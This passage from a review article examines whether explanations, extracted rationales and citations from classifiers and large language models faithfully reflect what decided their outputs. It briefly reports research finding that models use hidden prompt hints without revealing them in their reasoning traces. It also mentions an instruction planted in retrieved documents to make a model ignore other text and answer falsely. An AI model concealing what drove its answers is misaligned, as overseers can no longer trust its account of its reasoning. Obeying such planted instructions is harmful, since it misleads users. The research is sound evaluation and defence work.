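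These counts come from 13 people, and Chen and colleagues call their analysis exploratory. Most of the study's participants also had a good deal of experience with machine learning. The advantage of similar biographies is also doubtful. In an experiment with 274 participants, Casolin and colleagues found that highlighting important features, showing examples, or doing both didn't improve any form of reliance over advice without explanation. Explanations that included examples were associated with more acceptance of wrong advice, even though they seemed to make the predictions easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues' participants had to talk through every decision, which may have made them study the examples more closely than people normally would.

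Professionals may respond differently from crowd workers, because they have firmer views and more to lose from a mistake. Chen and colleagues cite a study of child welfare caseworkers in which less experienced staff followed an algorithm's risk scores more closely, while senior staff did more screening of their own. Casolin and colleagues cite a comparison of explanation styles in a clinical setting that found no significant difference in how often people accepted the recommendations. We can't conclude from either finding whether a doctor or a lawyer makes better decisions when she sees a highlighted passage.

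Recruiting such people is expensive, and some researchers now simulate them. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) prompts the language model Qwen3-14B to judge, with and without explanations, whether another model is toxic. A simulation like this can show whether an explanation contains information that would improve the decision, but not whether a tired moderator would use that information or just skim the coloured words.

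### Highlights or sentences

Part of the problem may be that readers have to work out for themselves why the highlighted words matter. In *BiasX* (2023), Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues gave content moderators written explanations of the stereotype a post implies. Over 450 crowd workers judged posts from sites such as Reddit and Twitter. Some saw no explanation, some saw only the name of the group the post was about, and others saw a full explanation written by either the researchers or GPT-3.5.

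On subtly toxic posts, where people often miss the insult, the researchers' explanations improved accuracy by 7.2 per cent, while explanations from GPT-3.5 improved it by 2.4 per cent. The contrast with the Wikipedia experiment is plausible, because a post can be insulting without containing an insulting word, which leaves nothing obvious to highlight. However, the two studies used different posts and asked different questions, so they don't directly compare written explanations with highlighted words. An explanation that names a stereotype also strongly suggests that the post is toxic. Moderators may have been partly following a hint, as Lai and Tan's workers did, in which case the benefit would depend on how often the hint was right.

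## What becomes of extracted evidence when the predictor is a large language model?

A large language model can label a review without any training on labelled reviews, and if the user asks, it will also quote the words that support the label. The quotation looks just like a rationale and takes almost no effort to get. But the model receives the whole review, and the quotation is only more text that it generates. Unlike the mask in a select-then-predict model, the quotation doesn't determine what the predictor receives unless someone designs the system that way.

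*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem to how these models generate text. They produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each a probable continuation of the text so far. When a model is asked for evidence, the passage it quotes is likewise a probable continuation of the request, so the quoted words may not have led to the answer.

### Three ways to ask for a quotation

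Suppose someone asks a language model to rate a beer's appearance from the review "pours a lovely amber color but smells faintly of cardboard", and to quote its evidence. Suppose also that remarks about smell wrongly lower the model's rating, as they did with the brewery's classifier. The request can be set up in at least three ways.

A large language model can give its answer before it quotes any evidence. For example, it might give three stars out of five and then quote "lovely amber color". Because the model writes the quotation after the rating, the quotation can't have influenced the rating.

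The model can instead quote first and then answer in the same conversation. The quotation can then influence the rating, because the model reads its own earlier output. But the model still reads the whole review, so "cardboard" can still lower the rating to three stars.

In the remaining design, one call to the model extracts the evidence, and a separate call receives only the question and the extract. The model might give four stars based on "lovely amber color" alone. In the table, $x$ is the review, $r$ is the quotation and $a$ is the answer.

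| Design | What the answer depends on | Can the quotation influence the answer? | Can "cardboard" lower the rating directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, then quote | $p(a \mid x)$ | No | Yes |
| Quote, then answer in the same conversation | $p(a \mid x, r)$ | Yes | Yes |
| Extract, then answer in a separate call | $p(a \mid r)$ | Yes | No |

Only the design with separate calls restores the guarantee of select-then-predict models that the predictor never sees the excluded text. The stricter version of the overdose system uses this design but replaces the second call with a classifier.

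A mask meets the conditions for the guarantee automatically because it can only copy words from the review. A language model, however, may paraphrase or add a remark such as "overall a mediocre beer" to its extract. A program therefore has to check that every extracted phrase occurs in the review and pass nothing else from the first call to the second. In the second call, the model can also use what it learned in training. If the extract names a famous beer, the model may rate it by reputation.

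The design also doesn't rule out a coded selection. The first call still reads "cardboard" and could leave "lovely" out of the extract, so that the second call gives three stars after all. Two calls that weren't trained together are unlikely to share an arbitrary code based on positions or punctuation, but the second call doesn't need to learn a code to be affected by the omission of a word of praise. If developers trained the first call by rewarding it for the second call's accuracy, they would bring back the incentives of the 2016 method.

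### Deleting what the model quoted

Most tests have let the model see the full text when it answers. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify 100 sentences from film reviews and to explain each answer, either by scoring every word or by listing only the most important ones, about a fifth of the sentence. ChatGPT answered first in some runs and explained first in others.

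Asking for an explanation seems to have made ChatGPT less accurate. It was right on 92 per cent of the sentences without explaining, 88 per cent when it answered first and then scored the words, and 85 per cent when it scored the words first. With short lists instead of scores, the last two figures fell to 83 and 80 per cent. Each percentage point represents one sentence, so the gap between the two orders could easily be chance. The instruction to explain may account for the drop from 92 to 88, since it was already in the prompt when ChatGPT answered, while the explanation came afterwards and can't have changed the answer. Huang and colleagues point out that a different prompt effectively makes a different model. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) also notes that requests for explanations can lower performance, and argues that a faithful explanation requires separating the decision from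 the explanation.

Huang and colleagues then deleted words and queried ChatGPT again. They had no access to its internal probabilities, so they used the confidence figure it wrote next to each answer. In the runs where ChatGPT answered before scoring the words, the words it scored highest had a comprehensiveness of 0.27 and a sufficiency of 0.22. LIME's words did about as well, with 0.27 and 0.20. ChatGPT gave its scores along with its answer, while LIME needed an average of 183 queries and about 20 minutes per sentence.

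That is a good result for self-explanation only if the tests can separate good explanations from bad ones, and Huang and colleagues doubt that they can. Sentences averaged 18 words, but ChatGPT scored the words in round numbers, with only three to six different values per sentence, and its confidence hardly changed when a single word was removed. The comparison also lacks a baseline of random words. A simpler check is to remove the words on ChatGPT's short lists and see whether the label changes. It changed for 31 per cent of the sentences when ChatGPT answered first and for 34 per cent when it listed the words first. In about two thirds of cases, ChatGPT gave the same label without the words it had called most important. Some of these labels may have been guesses, because ChatGPT was instructed to do its best even if a sentence made no sense.

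Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, dropped the confidence figures and allowed the answer "unknown". They asked a model to list the words without which nobody could determine a text's sentiment. A program replaced those words with a visible redaction mark, which disturbs the grammar less than deletion does. The model then classified the redacted text in a new session, because in the old one it might have changed its answer to match its list. The list failed the test if the model could still classify the text.

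The results depended on the model and the task. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters passed the check fairly consistently on two tasks, identifying whether one text implies another and answering simple questions about where a person is, but not on film reviews. Mistral, with a tenth of the parameters, did much better on film reviews than every other model. Rewording the prompts made little difference. Madsen and colleagues conclude that users should not trust such explanations in general.

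Madsen and colleagues' check fails a list whenever the remaining words support the same label, even if the listed words did settle the answer. The check can also be too lenient. A model may answer "unknown" because a text is full of redaction marks, whatever words they cover, and a model that redacted the entire text would pass. Madsen and colleagues mention the possibility of full redaction but did not observe it. They add that a model could pass without any access to its own workings. Its answers and explanations will be consistent if it classifies texts as people do and names the words that people would name.

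They also tried explanations that change the input. Llama 2 rejected an applicant with a biology degree for a senior software job. When asked for a small edit to the résumé that would make it accept him, it changed the degree to computer science, and in a new session it accepted the edited résumé. A different degree would therefore have been enough to change the answer. But a different employer might also have been enough, so the applicant can't be sure that his degree was the main reason.

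### Explanations from newer models

*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that extracts quoted by models with two to eight billion parameters agreed well with human judgement but did not always describe how the model had decided. The models in all these early tests are now old, but *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the method of redacting the listed words and asking the model again.

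*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that both faithfulness and plausibility rose with model size. The edits that larger models proposed changed their own decisions more often, and more of them fell on words that people had marked as evidence. When the prompt guided the models with rationales, however, their edits became smaller and closer to the human marks but changed the decision less often. The study suggests that such rationales may reflect the structure of the prompt more than the decision.

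*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead tested whether a model's explanations help other language models predict its behaviour. With the explanations, the other models' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which removed 11.0 to 36.5 per cent of the errors they had made without them. Every model tested gave explanations that helped. The benefit grew with size across six Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary models, so above a modest level of ability, a larger model may not give better explanations.

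This is evidence that the explanations contain information about how the models decide. It doesn't show that any particular explanation is reliable, since even in the best case about two thirds of the errors remained. An explanation could also help with most predictions and still omit what decided a particular answer.

Luo (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. In the beer example, quoting only "lovely amber color" is incomplete, because "cardboard" lowered the rating. If the model would have given three stars without the phrase about color, the quotation is also unsound. Deleting the quoted words, as Huang and Madsen did, can expose an unsound quotation. Finding an omission requires changing the words the model did not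 quote, or running the model on the quotation alone. Luo observes that earlier methods that need no retraining mostly address unsoundness, and reports that a removal-based method made explanations more faithful on two datasets and for several model families.

Many current models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Unlike a quotation, this trace can give the steps from the evidence to the answer. It might show, for example, that the model counted the smell of cardboard against the beer's appearance. The trace can influence the answer, but the model still has access to the whole input, as in the second design. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises the doubts about these traces. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning, and later tests found that newer reasoning models also seldom revealed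 hints that had clearly influenced their answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, however, reached the same favourable conclusion when the predictors received reasoning traces instead of explanations. Both findings can hold because the hint tests measure whether traces reveal one influence planted by the researchers, while the prediction test averages over many ordinary cases. The absence of cardboard from a trace is therefore weak evidence that it did not affect the answer.

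### Passages that support an answer and passages that caused it

People now encounter extracted evidence most often as citations. An assistant retrieves documents, answers a question from them, and cites a passage after each statement. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of attribution that such a citation could provide: corroborative attribution, which identifies passages that support the statement, and contributive attribution, which identifies passages that caused the model to write it.

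Suppose a retrieved article mentions that a brewery opened its second site in 1998, and the assistant writes that the brewery was founded in 1998. A search for passages that support this statement would find nothing, but a search for its cause would find the sentence about the second site, which the model misread. An article may also give the correct founding date while the model supplies the date from what it learned in training, in which case the passage supports the statement but did not cause it. Readers need support to check whether a statement is true, while developers need the cause to understand why the model went wrong.

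ContextCite estimates the cause by removing sentences, much as LIME removes words. Let the retrieved documents $C$ contain $d$ sentences, and let $v$ be a string of $d$ zeros and ones that records which of them the model receives. For a statement $R$ that the model has already written in response to a question $Q$, the program computes

$$f(v) = p(R \mid C_v, Q),$$

the probability that the model would write the same statement from the remaining sentences $C_v$. It does this for a number of random strings, in which each sentence has an even chance of staying. Each such removal is called an ablation. Next it converts the probabilities to log-odds, $g = \log \frac{f}{1 - f}$, which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a sum of weights. It then fits

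$$\min_{w,\, b} \sum_i \big(g(v_i) - w \cdot v_i - b\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|.$$

The weight $w_j$ is the score of sentence $j$. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a text of 98 sentences. Two of those sentences were responsible for nearly all of the effect.

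Removing each sentence in turn would take 98 runs here and would give misleading scores when documents repeat each other. Suppose two articles both give the founding date. The model writes the correct date with a probability of 0.9 if it has either article or both, and 0.1 if it has neither. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both would score zero. Random removals sometimes leave out both, and a plain linear fit gives each article a weight of 2.2.

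Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on question answering and news summaries with two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the original statement fell. With only 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores from attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and one-at-a-time removal. Attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi-3, which is another reason not to rely on it. The test resembles the procedure that produced ContextCite's scores, so it favours methods based on removal. But removing whole sentences leaves mostly grammatical text, so the deletion problem is less severe than with single words.

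The scores also helped Llama check its own statements. It separated correct statements from incorrect ones better when given only the top-scoring sentences than when given the full documents. This combines the two kinds of attribution, first finding what caused a statement and then checking whether it supports the statement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also planted instructions in the documents, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95 per cent of the time.

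### Training a model to cite what it used

ContextCite needs dozens of extra runs for every statement. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use ablation to train a model that then writes better citations by itself, and they name Lei and colleagues' work as one of their inspirations. The model writes a statement $R$ and then cites a set of sentences $E$, so this is the design that answers first. Two scores rate the citation:

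$$\text{drop} = \log p(R \mid C) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E), \qquad \text{hold} = \log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C).$$

The first is comprehensiveness in logarithms, and the second is sufficiency with its sign reversed. When they are added, the probability from the full documents cancels:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(R \mid E) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus E).$$

If the model gives the statement a probability of 0.60 with all the documents, 0.50 with only the cited sentences and 0.05 with those sentences removed, the drop is 2.48, the hold is −0.18 and the reward is 2.30. The reward is computed from the model's own probabilities, so nobody has to mark the right citations.

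Chuang and colleagues use the reward in two ways. The model can draw ten candidate citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. They can also train the model on 2,000 examples that show the same answer with its original citations and with higher-reward ones, so that the higher-reward ones become more probable. They began with LongCite-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B already trained to cite on 45,000 examples. The benchmark covers questions and summaries based on long documents, and GPT-4o judges whether each cited passage supports its statement.

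| Method | Citation F1 | Average citation length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Best of ten candidates | 77.5 | 93.4 |
| Training on the reward | 77.9 | 105.7 |
| Training, then best of ten | 79.1 | 94.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 | 92.7 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 | 100.8 |

Answer quality stayed almost unchanged despite the 5.3-point gain, going from 69.6 before training to 69.8 after. Both halves of the reward contributed. On one of the five datasets, choosing among candidates by the drop alone raised F1 from 64.1 to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by their sum to 68.8.

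The reward measures whether a citation influenced the model's statement, while GPT-4o is used to judge whether the citation supports it. The table therefore shows that citations chosen for their influence also tend to support the model's statements, but not how often they identify the real cause. The test is also unfair to ContextCite. If the model misread a passage, ContextCite would be correct to cite that passage as the cause, but the citation would count as an error here. ContextCite also ran on a different version of Llama, without the 45,000 examples.

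A model trained on the reward can learn to cite more text without learning to cite the right text, because the best of ten candidates tend to be slightly longer than the originals. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training pairs. Without that step, the average citation grew to 153 tokens and F1 on the same dataset fell to 60.5, lower than before training. With 8,000 examples instead of 2,000, citations grew to 195 tokens even with the added sentences, and most of the gain disappeared.

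### Small selectors against a language model

If a language model can quote its evidence on request, training a selector may no longer be necessary. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with their small recurrent models, which they trained with an attacker that tries to mislead the predictor. They fine-tuned Llama on the review labels in one setup and gave it two reviews with marked evidence as examples in the other. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with human marks, with the small models set to select about a tenth of the text.

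| Task | Llama, fine-tuned | Llama, two examples | 2016 method with attacker | FR with attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer appearance | 60.2 | 15.7 | 57.8 | 57.7 |
| Beer smell | 59.8 | 20.6 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| Beer palate | 50.4 | 16.4 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| Hotel location | 46.8 | 51.6 | 51.7 | 57.3 |
| Hotel service | 53.3 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 47.7 |
| Hotel cleanliness | 39.9 | 41.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |

The small models did best on three tasks and Llama on the other three. Liu and colleagues did not control how much text Llama quoted because, they say, language models are bad at counting. Llama's precision and recall imply that the fine-tuned version quoted roughly 9 to 11 per cent of a beer review, so the comparison is fair there. On hotel reviews it quoted only about 5 or 6 per cent, which limits its recall. The small models score higher when they select other amounts of text, up to 82.7 for appearance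 with a fifth of the text, but no fine-tuned Llama run quoted that much.

Llama's very low scores on beer with two examples probably have more to do with the instructions than with its ability to find evidence. In one case, it was asked to judge appearance but quoted praise for the taste and aftertaste. It also sometimes ignored the required format, and Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 pick the quotations out of its replies. They don't report Llama's accuracy, because about half of the fine-tuned model's replies on two of the hotel tasks contained no clear label.

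Llama-3.1-8B dates from 2024 and was small even then, so the result is weak evidence about the best models of 2026, which may well follow such instructions better. The small models were also trained on tens of thousands of labelled reviews, and many users have none. But the required format puts the label before the evidence, so even quotations that matched the human marks perfectly would lack the exclusion guarantee.

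A small selector can also work with a large model. Liu and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, training a small selector on a specialised dataset and then fine-tuning a large model only on the extracts, so that the large model doesn't pick up biases from the rest of the text. A small selector could also replace the first call in the design that uses separate calls. It would select an exact subset of the words, so no program would have to check for paraphrases, and its developers could set the length of the extract.
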